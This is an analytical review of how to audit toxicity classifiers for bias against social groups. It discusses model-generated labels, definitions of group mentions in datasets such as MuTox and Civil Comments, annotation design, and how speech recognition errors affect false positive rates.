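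Results on toxicity are a little better. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of eight demographic attributes on five small open models. Four of the models agreed better with annotators when the prompt contained one to three attributes, and using all eight was never best. The gains were small, with Mistral-7B's kappa rising from 0.276 to 0.323. Eight attributes give 255 combinations, and picking the best of so many overstates how well it works. On offensiveness, most of the five models did best with no attributes in the prompt.

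Personas make a model's labels more varied. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, gave two small models 1,000 invented personas and found that each persona changed the labels in a consistent way. But one model's labels generally agreed less with the human majority when it had a persona. Varied labels can resemble those of a diverse panel without matching what any real group thinks.

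A more promising approach uses people to correct the model's averages. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on how offensive different age groups find texts. Confidence intervals calculated from the model's labels alone contained the true figure only 12% of the time, or 13% with personas. Two methods that combined model labels with some human labels raised this to 95%. One of them, prediction-powered inference, works roughly like this:

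Corrected average = model's average on all samples + average of (human label − model label) on samples with both

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 comments toxic. People also label 500 of these comments and mark 26% toxic, while the model marks 32% of the same 500 toxic. Subtracting this 6-point difference from the model's overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 24%. This corrects the average but not individual labels, and an audit would still need enough human labels for each group.

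### Labelling recordings

There is less evidence on models that label audio. *Beyond Content* (2026) presents a speech toxicity dataset for which audio models such as Gemini first described each real recording in words. GPT-4o then read the description and decided whether the clip was harmful, what kind of harm it contained, and whether the harm lay in the words, the tone or both. GPT-4o could not hear the clip, so it could not recover a sarcastic tone that the description had left out. Of the dataset's 16,232 toxic clips, 41% are toxic only because of their tone, so a model that read only transcripts could not identify them.

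*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for audio models, uses MuTox to test how well models detect toxicity without special training, and scores them against the human labels. Omar and colleagues tested audio models as annotators, but only on judgements of synthetic speech, on which people hardly agreed with one another (0.01 and 0.05). Neither study shows whether a model could replace the people who listened to the MuTox clips.

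### Circular evaluation

Errors in machine labels do the most damage when developers use a test set labelled by one model to judge similar models. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless samples that mention a group, and the labelling model marks 100 of them as toxic. Classifier A, from the same model family, makes the same 100 mistakes and 20 others. Classifier B works differently and makes 60 mistakes, only 10 of which match the labelling model's. Measured against the machine labels, A appears to make 20 mistakes and B 140, even though A actually makes twice as many as B.

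| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless samples wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| True false positive rate | 12% | 6% |
| Mistakes the test set counts as correct | 100 | 10 |
| Measured false positive rate | 20/900 = 2.2% | 50/900 = 5.6% |

Classifier A makes twice as many mistakes as the other classifier, but its measured error rate is less than half as high. A larger test set would not correct this, because the labels contain the same errors that the classifier makes.

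Using another company's model as the labeller may not avoid shared errors. Across the target groups in TRuST, the accuracy of GPT-4o and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the two models tended to do badly on the same groups. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right. Atil and colleagues also report 20% higher accuracy on texts written by GPT-3, which made up 40% of their test set, than on texts written by people. A test set with a lot of machine-written text could therefore overstate how well classifiers would do on real comments.

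Circularity is less of a risk when models label only the training data. A classifier may learn the labelling model's bias against mentions of a group, but a test set with human labels can reveal it. Models are often the only affordable way to label hundreds of thousands of samples, and a design like TRuST's at least makes it possible to measure the error.

A model can also propose labels for people to review. This saves time, but reviewers may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have chosen themselves. It is safer if they label each sample before they see the model's suggestion. They should also check samples that the model labelled harmless, or they will not find the abuse it missed. It is less risky to use a model only to preselect possible group mentions, as Jigsaw did, and leave the toxicity label to people.

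The final labels of a test set need the strongest evidence. A small audit also gains little from using a model to produce them, because people would still have to label about 100 samples to test the model, and more to test it on each group.

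## What counts as mentioning a group

Discussion teams, crowds, panels of insiders and language models all need instructions that define what the group label should record. Those instructions can determine whether an audit finds a gap, because counting every "she" as a mention of women gives a different false positive rate from counting only words such as "woman". Datasets also use group labels for different things, so an auditor has to check what each label describes before comparing error rates.

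### Mention, target, speaker and dialect

| What the label records | Fairness question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Groups the sample mentions | Does the classifier flag harmless talk about some groups more often? |
| Group or person a toxic sample attacks (the target) | Does the classifier miss more abuse of some groups? |
| The speaker's own group | Does the classifier flag harmless speech by members of some groups more often? |
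| The speaker's dialect | Does the classifier flag harmless speech in some dialects more often? |

Often only some of these labels apply to a text. A Black woman who writes about her dinner in African American English mentions no group and attacks nobody. "My Muslim neighbour thinks you're an idiot" mentions Muslims but attacks the listener. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They should lock you up!", which is a threat but not hate speech, even if the victim belongs to a minority. Nothing in the sentence ties the threat to the victim's group. If it included a slur for that group, it would both mention and target the group.

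Target labels help find missed abuse, but if a dataset has them only for toxic samples, they can't be used to calculate a group's false positive rate, because that requires harmless samples with group labels. The students who annotated TRuST chose a target for every text, including the 52% of their 11,498 texts that were harmless. For those harmless texts, the "target" label records a group the text mentions. The word "target" may still have led students to skip groups that a text names only in passing.

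The speaker's group matters most for reclaimed slurs. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets in which non-binary people seemed to use slurs without hostility. They turned the tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators shared the work of judging whether each sentence would be harmful if a member of the group had written it and if an outsider had. Five language models did worst on sentences that showed signs of an in-group author. On these sentences, their F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful samples found, was at most 0.24 out of 1.

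The experiment is good evidence for giving the same words two toxicity labels, but the F1 score probably overstates how badly the models would do on ordinary posts. The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic. F1 also tends to be low when few samples are harmful, because even a moderate number of false positives then outnumbers the true positives. Most of the behaviours in the annotators' definition of harm counted only if an outsider did them, so the definition produced some of the difference between the two labels.

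*SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, also annotates the author's in-group or out-group status as a separate task. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that even this division is too coarse, because members of the same community disagree about reclaimed slurs.

Toxicity models can also treat dialects differently. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested. The bias tended to persist when they compared tweets containing the same keyword. A higher flagging rate does not prove that the flags are wrong, so an auditor also needs reliable toxicity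 labels for samples in each dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites earlier research in which the false positive rate for African American English reached 46%.

A recent review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), discusses bias against dialects and bias against identity words under one heading. The two may need different remedies. Adding harmless sentences with the word "gay" to the training data would do little for someone whose dialect the classifier mistakes for abuse. Bell and colleagues mention bias against African American English as background, but their annotators did not record the speaker's dialect or group.

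### The rules for MuTox

The MuTox annotators marked whether each audio clip referred, explicitly or implicitly, to any of six categories: gender identities, sexualities, religious groups, racial or ethnic groups, disabilities, and social classes. They could tick several categories or "None of the above". For each category they ticked, they then specified which group the clip mentioned, and could type an answer if no option fitted.

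References to a single member of a group counted, as did indirect references through a name, a pronoun or a grammatical ending. The annotators wrote a shared list of examples, including these:

| Example | Group mention? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "She crossed the road" | Yes | The pronoun refers to a woman |
| "Llámala, por favor" ("Call her, please") | Yes | The pronoun refers to a woman |
| "Their pronouns are they/them" | Yes | The sentence refers to a person who uses gender-neutral pronouns |
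| "They went to the party together" | No | The plural pronoun is gender-neutral |
| "Alex went shopping" | No | The name is gender-neutral |

This rule works differently in English and Spanish. Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so the ordinary translation of "She crossed the road" is "Cruzó la calle", which does not reveal the person's gender and would not count. But a woman who says "Estoy cansada" ("I'm tired") reveals her gender through the adjective's ending, while the English sentence does not reveal it. The share of clips that mention women is therefore not directly comparable between the two languages. The annotators made an exception for masculine endings used as the default for mixed groups, but they may be unable to tell a mixed group from a group of men in a clip of a few seconds.

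During their discussions, the annotators refined the rules in four ways:

- A reference to all religions or all believers is not a mention of a specific religious group.
- A description of a sexual practice is not a mention of a sexuality unless the speaker also mentions an orientation. "I'm gonna have sex with this guy" has only a gender label, presumably because of the word "guy".
- "Gay" and "lesbian" are not mentions of a gender unless something else in the clip makes the gender explicit.
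- "Deformity" is a mention of physical disability unless the context suggests otherwise.

Without the rule about "gay" and "lesbian", the gender category would include most of the clips about sexuality. But the rule seems inconsistent with the one on names. A first name counts as a mention of gender and "lesbian" does not, even though "lesbian" is a more reliable sign that a speaker means a woman than most first names are. An audit of talk about women will therefore miss some clips about lesbians.

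Annotators can also easily forget a rule this broad. One published Spanish example says that "he was a very bad person" who killed many Jews. It opens with the pronoun "él" ("he"), so it should have a gender label as well as a religious one, but the paper lists only the religious one. The table may be abbreviated, or the annotators may have overlooked a pronoun that seemed irrelevant.

The team kept every option that at least two of the three annotators had ticked. If one person ticked gender and religion, another only gender and the third only religion, the clip received both labels, although only one person had chosen that combination. Annotators could then object during the review stages.

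### Lists of categories

For Civil Comments, Jigsaw's crowd workers chose the groups each comment mentioned from a fixed list. The list covered five categories, which did not include social class. The version that Borkan and colleagues print has 23 options and leaves out "Asian", although they report results for Asian people and the released data has a column for them. Borkan and colleagues chose the options to balance coverage against the workers' accuracy and the number of examples for each group. Their paper gives no rule for pronouns, so workers may have applied different rules.

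*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), a Google project on finding identity terms in text, used a much narrower rule. Its annotators marked words such as "woman", "Muslim" or "trans", but not pronouns, personal names or religious figures. "She crossed the road" therefore counts as mentioning a group in MuTox but not in TIDE.

The MuTox annotators disagreed about groups roughly as often as about toxicity, even though they had detailed guidelines. The hardest question was what belonged under "Racial or ethnic groups", because speakers rarely make clear whether they mean a nationality, an ethnicity or the speakers of a language. "The French" could mean any of the three. After long discussions, the annotators agreed on all but one sample. The final labels under this heading include "german", "french" and "english", so the annotators evidently accepted at least some nationalities.

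The students who labelled TRuST agreed more on the target (alpha of 0.66) than on toxicity (0.56). They picked the target from a closed list, which may be easier than deciding whether a passing reference counts. Klu and Sethi avoided the problem with nationality by putting race, nationality and ethnicity in one category. That seems the better design, provided the dataset also stores the specific group. Annotators then don't have to make a distinction that the speaker never made, and an auditor can still calculate separate rates for Black people and Germans.

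### How a broad rule changes the error rate

Suppose an audit set contains 1,000 harmless samples. A hundred contain an identity word such as "woman" or "gay", 400 contain only a gendered pronoun, and the other 500 contain neither.

| Harmless samples | Number | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an identity word | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| With only a gendered pronoun | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| With neither | 500 | 25 | 5% |

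Under the narrow rule, the false positive rate for samples that mention a group is 20%. Under the broad rule, it is 36 out of 500, or 7.2%. The narrow rule also counts the pronoun samples as not mentioning a group, so the false positive rate for samples without a mention becomes 41 out of 900, or 4.6%. The gap between the two rates is then about 15 percentage points under the narrow rule and about 2 points under the broad one, although the classifier and the toxicity labels are the same.

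Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The figure from the broad rule measures how a classifier treats all talk about people whose gender is apparent. The figure from the narrow rule measures how it treats identity words, which have caused most of the known problems. In the MuTox audit, two of the four classifiers had a lower false positive rate on clips that mention a group than on other clips. Those clips include mentions by pronoun and name, so the result does not rule out a problem with identity words. Bell and colleagues do not report how many mentions were of each kind.

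Dataset makers should therefore record separately whether each mention is an identity word, a description without one, a pronoun, a name or a grammatical ending. Annotators already have to notice which of these they are relying on, so recording it would add little work. An auditor could then calculate the error rate under either rule and test whether a broad average hides a problem with particular words.

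### Which question to ask first

The MuTox annotators answered the toxicity question before the group question. The TRuST students labelled the target of every text first, then checked that label while labelling the text's toxicity.

Annotators can label the group or the toxicity first, and either order risks biasing the second label. An annotator who has just marked a comment as being about Muslims may be more alert to offence and label a harmless comment toxic, which could hide a classifier's false positive. An annotator who labels toxicity first may look harder for a group in comments they called toxic and overlook mentions in harmless ones. The first risk seems worse for measuring false positives, because it makes the toxicity label depend on the group.

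None of the experiments discussed here reverses the order of the group and toxicity questions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task. Every version covered the same 3,000 tweets and asked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
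|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Reversing the order of the questions for each tweet changed the results by at most 1.4 percentage points. Reversing the order of whole batches changed the share of offensive labels by 4.6 points, possibly because annotators were tired by the second batch. Putting both questions on one screen had the largest effect on offensive labels, lowering their share by about 7 points compared with using two screens per tweet.

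The MuTox interface also showed the toxicity and group questions on one screen, so annotators could see the group question before answering the toxicity question, and after a few clips they knew to expect it. But the effect Kern and colleagues found may not carry over to MuTox. Their one-screen version asked people to tick every label that applied, which makes it easy to leave one out, while MuTox annotators had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say".

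Language models seem to be more sensitive to such choices than people are. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same tweets to seven models in 12 versions of the task. The share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points across these versions, compared with about 3 points across the five versions given to people. The comparison is rough because the two sets of versions differed in more than question order. Each model was consistent across repeats of the same version (a median kappa of 0.91) but less so between versions (0.76). Getting similar labels from running a prompt three times is therefore weak evidence that the labels would stay the same if the layout changed.

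Klu and Sethi tested a more direct way of drawing attention to identity. At least ten crowd workers rated the toxicity of each of 298 Civil Comments. Some workers saw only the comment. Others also saw its identity terms highlighted and labeled with the group each refers to, and some of these were also shown whether each term was neutral or pejorative. Agreement rose by 10% when workers saw the group and by 14% when they saw both kinds of information.

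Agreement may be higher because workers follow the same hint, so it doesn't show that the labels are better. Klu and Sethi warn that this kind of help could bias the labels. They used only comments on which their tool's identity labels matched the existing human ones, so workers never saw a wrong hint. About 85% of the labels were "toxic", which leaves little evidence about harmless comments.

Information about the author also changes labels. When Sap et al. told annotators that a tweet was in African American English, they were significantly less likely to label it offensive. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. For an audit, it is safer to have different people assign the toxicity and group labels. A team too small for that could put the toxicity question on its own screen and reverse the order of the two questions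 for a random part of the samples. This would at least show whether the order affects the labels.

### Mentions that annotators miss

Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, searched Civil Comments for mentions that annotators had missed. They used an ontology, a structured vocabulary that links related concepts, with more than 14,000 entries on gender, sex and sexual orientation. They searched 18,948 texts in which annotators had found no mention of gender or sexual orientation, and found relevant terms in 575 (3%).

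One comment calls gender dysphoria a mental disorder. Gender dysphoria is distress that many transgender people experience, but none of the ten annotators connected the comment with LGBT people. In another comment, no annotator marked "pansies" as a reference to gay men. Annotators who don't know the vocabulary could be expected to make these mistakes.

Other cases are less clear. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assigned a group only if at least half of the annotators had chosen it, so some of the "missed" mentions had minority support. For example, four of ten annotators had marked homosexuality in a comment that uses the word "gay". The search also produced false matches, such as "serve" in a remark that some politicians are "unfit to serve". It matched "hon" in "Most liberals are white hon" as a transphobic slur, though the writer probably meant "honey". The true number of missed mentions could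 therefore be lower than 575, but it could also be higher, since the search can't find terms missing from the ontology.

Even a low rate of misses can matter for a group that is rarely mentioned. In the identity-labelled part of Civil Comments, annotators marked about 60 in 10,000 comments as mentioning transgender people. If they overlooked a mention in 0.3% of the other comments, they would have missed about 30 more, a third of all the comments that mention the group. The missed comments would probably be the ones with unfamiliar slang or indirect wording, so the 60 labelled comments would not be representative.

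### Word lists, classifiers and people

Klu and Sethi compiled a list of 15,123 identity terms and tested several ways of applying it against the human labels in Civil Comments. Matching whole words gave an F1 score of 91.1%, and a small model trained to recognise identity terms did only slightly better, at 91.9%.

The main difficulty is that some words have several meanings. A filter that accepted a term only when it described a person cut the false matches for race, nationality and ethnicity from 4,079 to 2,764, but increased the missed mentions from 32 to 586. An audit of rare groups is better off without this filter if people will check the matches anyway, because they can discard false matches but won't see the missed mentions. The scores may also overstate how well the list works, since Klu and Sethi counted only labels that matched one of its entries. They acknowledge that the list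 doesn't cover indirect signs such as "temple" for religion.

Models can recognise some indirect references but make other mistakes. GPT-4o agreed with the students on 75% of texts when choosing among the 24 target labels in TRuST, about the same as the best fine-tuned model. Its agreement fell to 66% when it had only the broad categories to choose from. Atil and colleagues report that GPT-4o confused "ethnicity" and "other" with "no target". These errors are particularly harmful in an audit because they move samples between the group and the comparison set.

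People understand context better, but crowd workers are not very consistent without help. In another TIDE experiment, crowd workers marked the identity terms in 337 comments. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.40 without help and 0.76 when they saw matches from the word list. The time per judgement also fell, from 82.5 to 45.5 seconds. Some of the gain in agreement must come from workers accepting the same suggestions.

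For a small test set, a word list is probably best used as a check after people have labelled the samples. Someone who knows the group's vocabulary can then review every sample where the list found a term but the annotators recorded no mention. This catches oversights like the one about gender dysphoria without influencing the annotators' first judgement. If a list or model has preselected samples from a large collection, the auditor should also have people read a random selection of the rest to estimate how many mentions the search missed.

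### Overlapping groups and local categories

A sample can mention more than one group, but some datasets allow only one group label per sample. In the human-labelled part of TRuST, the target counts add up to the number of texts, so each text has one label. A comment about Black women has to be labelled either "black" or "woman", and nobody can later find the comments about both. MuTox and Civil Comments allow several labels.

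The error rate for a whole group can hide a higher rate for people who also belong to another group. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 12 of 40 harmless samples about Muslim women and 8 of 160 about other women. Its false positive rate is 10% for women overall, but 30% for Muslim women and 5% for other women.

Categories can also split a group's clips. The MuTox labels include "jewish" under both religion and ethnicity, which is reasonable, since the word can mean either. But an auditor who calculates rates by category could divide a small number of clips between the two. Among the racial and ethnic labels, "european" also overlaps with "german" and "french", so an auditor needs a rule for whether a clip about Germans also counts as one about Europeans.

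No list of groups suits every country. Suvarna and colleagues chose their eight groups for North America, where their annotators lived, and treated "Latino" and "Mexican" as separate groups. Khurana and colleagues point out that Belgian criminal law protects groups defined by language, while Dutch law does not. They also advise dataset makers to decide whether attacks on dominant groups count as hate speech. Whatever they decide, a mention label should include men, white people and straight people, because an auditor needs rates for these groups for comparison.

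Neither Civil Comments nor MuTox has a category for caste, a common ground for abuse in South Asia. MuTox annotators could have put it under social class or typed it in, but free text records only the groups that annotators think of. In India, a surname can reveal a person's caste, much as a first name can reveal gender. If a team applied the MuTox rules to Hindi, annotators would have to decide whether such a surname counts as a mention, and those without local knowledge would not realize there was anything to decide.

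## Recordings, transcripts and their correction

Annotators of a speech dataset can judge a clip by listening to it or reading a transcript. Reading is quicker, and it matches how many toxicity detectors for speech work. These are cascaded systems, in which automatic speech recognition turns the recording into text and a text classifier scores it. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, call cascades a strong baseline for many tasks but note that text leaves out the speaker's tone, which may be the only sign of sarcasm, and that recognition errors carry over to the next stage.

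Annotators who read automatic transcripts can be misled by the same recognition errors as a cascaded system. If the recogniser transcribes inoffensive speech as an insult, the annotator may label the clip toxic and the system may flag it, and the audit then counts the flag as correct. An audit can reveal such mistakes only if somebody has listened to the recording.

### Listening before reading

Bell and colleagues therefore recommend "speech first". The MuTox interface hid the transcript until annotators had answered the questions about toxicity and groups, so the speech recogniser's output could not influence those answers. In group reviews, the team also found that many clips that had seemed ambiguous became clearer when the annotators listened to the audio again.

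The team did not test this recommendation, because all six annotators listened first. A simple test would give half the annotators only corrected transcripts, then compare how many harmless clips each half called toxic.

Listening to recordings can bias annotators in a fairness audit. A voice reveals a speaker's accent and often their gender, and an annotator who finds a dialect aggressive may hear a threat in a harmless sentence. Bell and colleagues told annotators not to infer who was speaking, but that is harder when they hear a voice than when they read text. Listening still seems the better default, because the people toxic speech might hurt also hear the voice.

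The annotators found and corrected mistakes in the ASR transcripts of 21% of the samples, or about 410. All three annotators agreed on the transcripts for about 85% of the samples, compared with 66% for toxicity. About 5% of the samples went to review, and the annotators never agreed on a transcript for seven.

The 85% agreement rate probably makes the task look easier than it was, because annotators can easily agree that a correct transcript is correct. If they agreed on all of the 79% that were correct, they agreed on only another 6% of the samples, less than a third of the wrong transcripts. Some "corrected" transcripts are therefore a matter of judgement.

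### Four classifiers on the same clips

Bell and colleagues used their labels to test whether a classifier with access to the recording produces fewer false positives on clips that mention a group. They compared four classifiers:

| Classifier | Method | Training data | Input when scoring a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | Searches for words on a list of toxic terms | None | ASR transcript |
| Detoxify | Neural network | Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments, partly machine-translated | ASR transcript |
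| MuTox-ASR | Neural network | Text and speech | ASR transcript |
| MuTox | The same network | Text and speech | Recording and ASR transcript |

The last two can share a network because they use SONAR, an encoder that turns spoken and written sentences into the same kind of list of numbers. Costa-jussà and colleagues, who built MuTox, say the network takes either speech or text, while Bell and colleagues say it receives both. If the first description is right, the comparison shows the effect of replacing the transcript with speech, not the effect of adding speech to it.

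ETOX either finds a listed word or doesn't, so it has no threshold to adjust. For each of the other three classifiers, the team set a separate threshold for each language so that the classifier's precision (the share of flags that are correct) matched ETOX's on MuTox's validation clips. The team may have used the same clips for the test, since the 1,954 re-annotated clips probably come from the development (or validation) split.

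Bell and colleagues publish the false positive rates as bars without figures, so the directions are clearer than the sizes:

| Classifier | FPR | Change in FPR when clips mention a group | Flags on the 48 ambiguous clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | High | Rises | Some |
| Detoxify | Low | Falls | None |
| MuTox-ASR | High | Rises | Some |
| MuTox | Low | Falls | None |

The team compared only MuTox and MuTox-ASR on single groups. MuTox-ASR had a higher false positive rate on clips that mention women than on clips that mention no group, while MuTox had a lower one. MuTox-ASR's rate was also higher on clips that mention Muslims, but MuTox flagged no harmless clips in that group. Both classifiers had higher rates on clips that mention Black people than on clips that mention no group, and still higher rates on clips that mention White people, though the increases were smaller for MuTox. The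 final labels include 19 racial or ethnic groups, so most of these groups probably have few clips and the rates are uncertain.

Bell and colleagues suggest that MuTox-ASR learned to combine words with sound, and that without the sound, it relies too heavily on mentions of groups as a sign of toxicity.

### Few false positives or few flags

The conclusion that speech reduces bias is based on comparing MuTox with MuTox-ASR. Detoxify takes only text as input, but its false positive rate was also low, and was lower still for clips that mentioned a group, so a classifier evidently doesn't need the recording to do well on this measure. Detoxify's training data may have helped, since Civil Comments contains tens of thousands of harmless comments about groups.

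MuTox also had the lowest F1 score of the four. A classifier that flags very little will produce few false positives, and matching the classifiers on precision strengthens this effect. If recall is the share of toxic clips that a classifier finds, then:

FPR = recall × (toxic clips / harmless clips) × (1 − precision) / precision

At equal precision on the same clips, the false positive rate is simply proportional to recall. The figures that Costa-jussà and colleagues published for their English test set show how much this matters. The set has 486 toxic and 2,432 harmless clips, and they matched the classifiers at a precision of about 0.40, so the FPR is about 0.3 times the recall:

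| Classifier | Toxic clips found | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MuTox | 23% | 6.9% |
| ETOX | 31% | 9.3% |
| MuTox-ASR | 67% | 20.1% |

MuTox wrongly flags about a third as many harmless clips as MuTox-ASR, but it also finds about a third as many toxic ones. On the re-annotated clips, its precision was markedly higher than MuTox-ASR's, so the two reductions were not exactly proportional there. This could mean speech helps, or that MuTox's threshold was in effect stricter.

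AUC, the ranking measure that Borkan and colleagues used for Civil Comments, does not depend on a threshold. On the English test set, the same network had a lower AUC with speech (MuTox, 0.63) than with transcripts (MuTox-ASR, 0.75). Detoxify had an AUC of 0.71.

The direction of the changes is better evidence for Bell and colleagues. A stricter threshold would lower MuTox's false positive rate on all clips, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the rate falls on clips that mention a group while MuTox-ASR's rises. Without margins of error, however, it is hard to tell whether that difference is larger than chance would produce. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that each classifier finds the same share of toxic clips, such as half, and then compare false positives by group.

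For now, the experiment only supports advising developers who train a classifier on both speech and text to be wary of running it on transcripts alone.

### Ambiguous clips in a false positive rate

Bell and colleagues report the share of the 48 ambiguous clips that each classifier flagged and call it a false positive rate. A false positive rate covers only samples labelled harmless, and these clips have no such label, so calling it that treats every flag on them as a mistake. That is reasonable if a site deletes flagged clips automatically, but if human moderators review them first, they may want ambiguous clips to be flagged.

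Counting ambiguous clips as harmless can change the false positive rate for a small group. Suppose a classifier flags 4 of 40 harmless clips about a group and 3 of 5 ambiguous ones. Its false positive rate is 10% without the ambiguous clips and 15.6% (7 of 45) with them. Auditors should therefore report the flagged shares of harmless and ambiguous clips separately, as Bell and colleagues do, and say whether the main rate includes ambiguous clips.

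A result of no flags is also easier to achieve for a classifier that flags few clips of any kind, as MuTox does.

### The same test with corrected transcripts

Bell and colleagues ran the classifiers again on the corrected transcripts to find out whether recognition errors caused the bias. F1 scores rose slightly, but the false positive rates on clips that mention a group hardly changed. They conclude that developers who want to reduce bias should improve the classifier, because better transcription is unlikely to help much.

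This is the more convincing of the two experiments, because only the transcript changes between the runs. But an overall rate can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose 100 harmless clips mention a group:

| | Flagged on corrected transcript | Not flagged on corrected transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on ASR transcript | 8 | 4 |
| Not flagged on ASR transcript | 3 | 85 |

Correcting the transcripts lowers the false positive rate only from 12% to 11%, although recognition errors changed the classifier's result for seven clips. In four, the error caused a false positive. In the other three, it prevented one by removing the word that would have triggered it. A team with both transcripts can count these cases to check whether recognition errors harm some speakers in ways that don't show up in the average.

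The result may not hold in other languages. Bell and colleagues warn that recognisers make more errors in languages with less training data, where better transcription could help more. Costa-jussà and colleagues' results for 28 other languages vary a lot. On Dutch test clips, the network had an AUC of 0.87 with speech and 0.76 with transcripts, but on Greek clips the figures were 0.68 and 0.79. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that transcription quality may explain such differences. A team working in Dutch should probably not assume that correcting transcripts matters as little as it did in English.

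### Speakers whose words get lost

A speech recogniser's mistakes are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial recognisers had an average rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when the speakers used identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain it.

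More recent figures are lower but still unequal. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four services on speech from the US Pacific Northwest. The average word error rate was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (members of a Native American nation) and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The service mattered as much as the group. Amazon's error rate for African American speakers was 9%, lower than the rates of Apple, Google and IBM for Caucasian American speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which studies how such gaps change over time, describes them in its subtitle as "enduring", although developers often expect larger models to close them.

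These gaps are between groups of speakers, while the MuTox group labels record which groups a clip mentions. People often talk about their own group, so a recogniser that garbles more of what Black speakers say will probably also garble more of the clips that mention Black people.

Even a few wrong words in a transcript can make a model less sensitive to unsafe speech. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) had models score the safety of synthetic spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn at one of five levels of severity. For each level, they measured how far a model's average score fell below its score for safe dialogues, and used the smallest of the five drops as the model's sensitivity. A text-only Llama model had a sensitivity of 0.457 with perfect transcripts. With transcripts from two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, its sensitivity fell to 0.282 and 0.288,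 although the word error rates on unsafe turns were only 2% and 5%.

Ivry and Watanabe think the recogniser lost the few words that made a turn unsafe. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with more than twice as many errors did no worse. They also mention that the transcripts may have changed how the turns were divided. Either way, a low word error rate does not guarantee that a transcript is good enough for toxicity detection.

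Recognisers also output text that nobody spoke. The MuTox transcripts came from Whisper, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study that ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language impairment aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that invented passages were more common for people with speech impairments, especially in recordings with long pauses. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that invented text can be sexual as well as violent.

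Multiplying the two shares gives a harmful invention in about one clip in 260. At that rate, the 1,954 MuTox clips would include seven or eight such clips, too few to change an overall error rate much. But the harm falls mostly on disabled speakers, so an audit of their speech would need human transcripts more than most other audits.

Whisper can also produce text when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one version did so for 40.3% of such recordings, though the text often consisted of stock phrases common in subtitles.

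### Clips chosen for their words

Costa-jussà and colleagues used text to choose which clips annotators would label. For English and Spanish, they ran Detoxify on transcripts and sampled clips across its categories of toxicity, then added clips on which all its scores were below 0.5. For the other 28 languages they also used ETOX, and where Detoxify did not support the language, they ran it on matching English text. A polite sentence spoken in a menacing voice could therefore enter the dataset only among the clips presumed non-toxic.

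After labelling a clip toxic, the original annotators noted whether the cause was particular words, a raised voice, an aggressive tone or a veiled threat. But they could do this only for clips selected for annotation, and Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset "may be biased towards text-based toxicity". They argue that using several classifiers and thresholds reduces the problem. This may help with unusual wording, but none of the classifiers can detect tone because they all work on text.

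Few clips in the dataset are toxic through tone alone, so it barely tests the main advantage of a classifier that processes audio. The selection of clips also affects Detoxify's results. Many harmless clips were included because Detoxify scored their transcripts as toxic, so its false positive rate should be higher here than on ordinary speech, which makes its low rate more impressive. But toxic clips that Detoxify missed were less likely to be selected, so the test probably overstates how much toxicity it detects.

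### Datasets that label tone

*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 52,062 Mandarin clips, of which 16,727 are toxic. For each toxic clip, annotators recorded whether the toxicity came from specific words or from an angry, dismissive, sarcastic or threatening tone, and could choose more than one option. Specific words account for almost 8,000 labels and a threatening tone for about 560.

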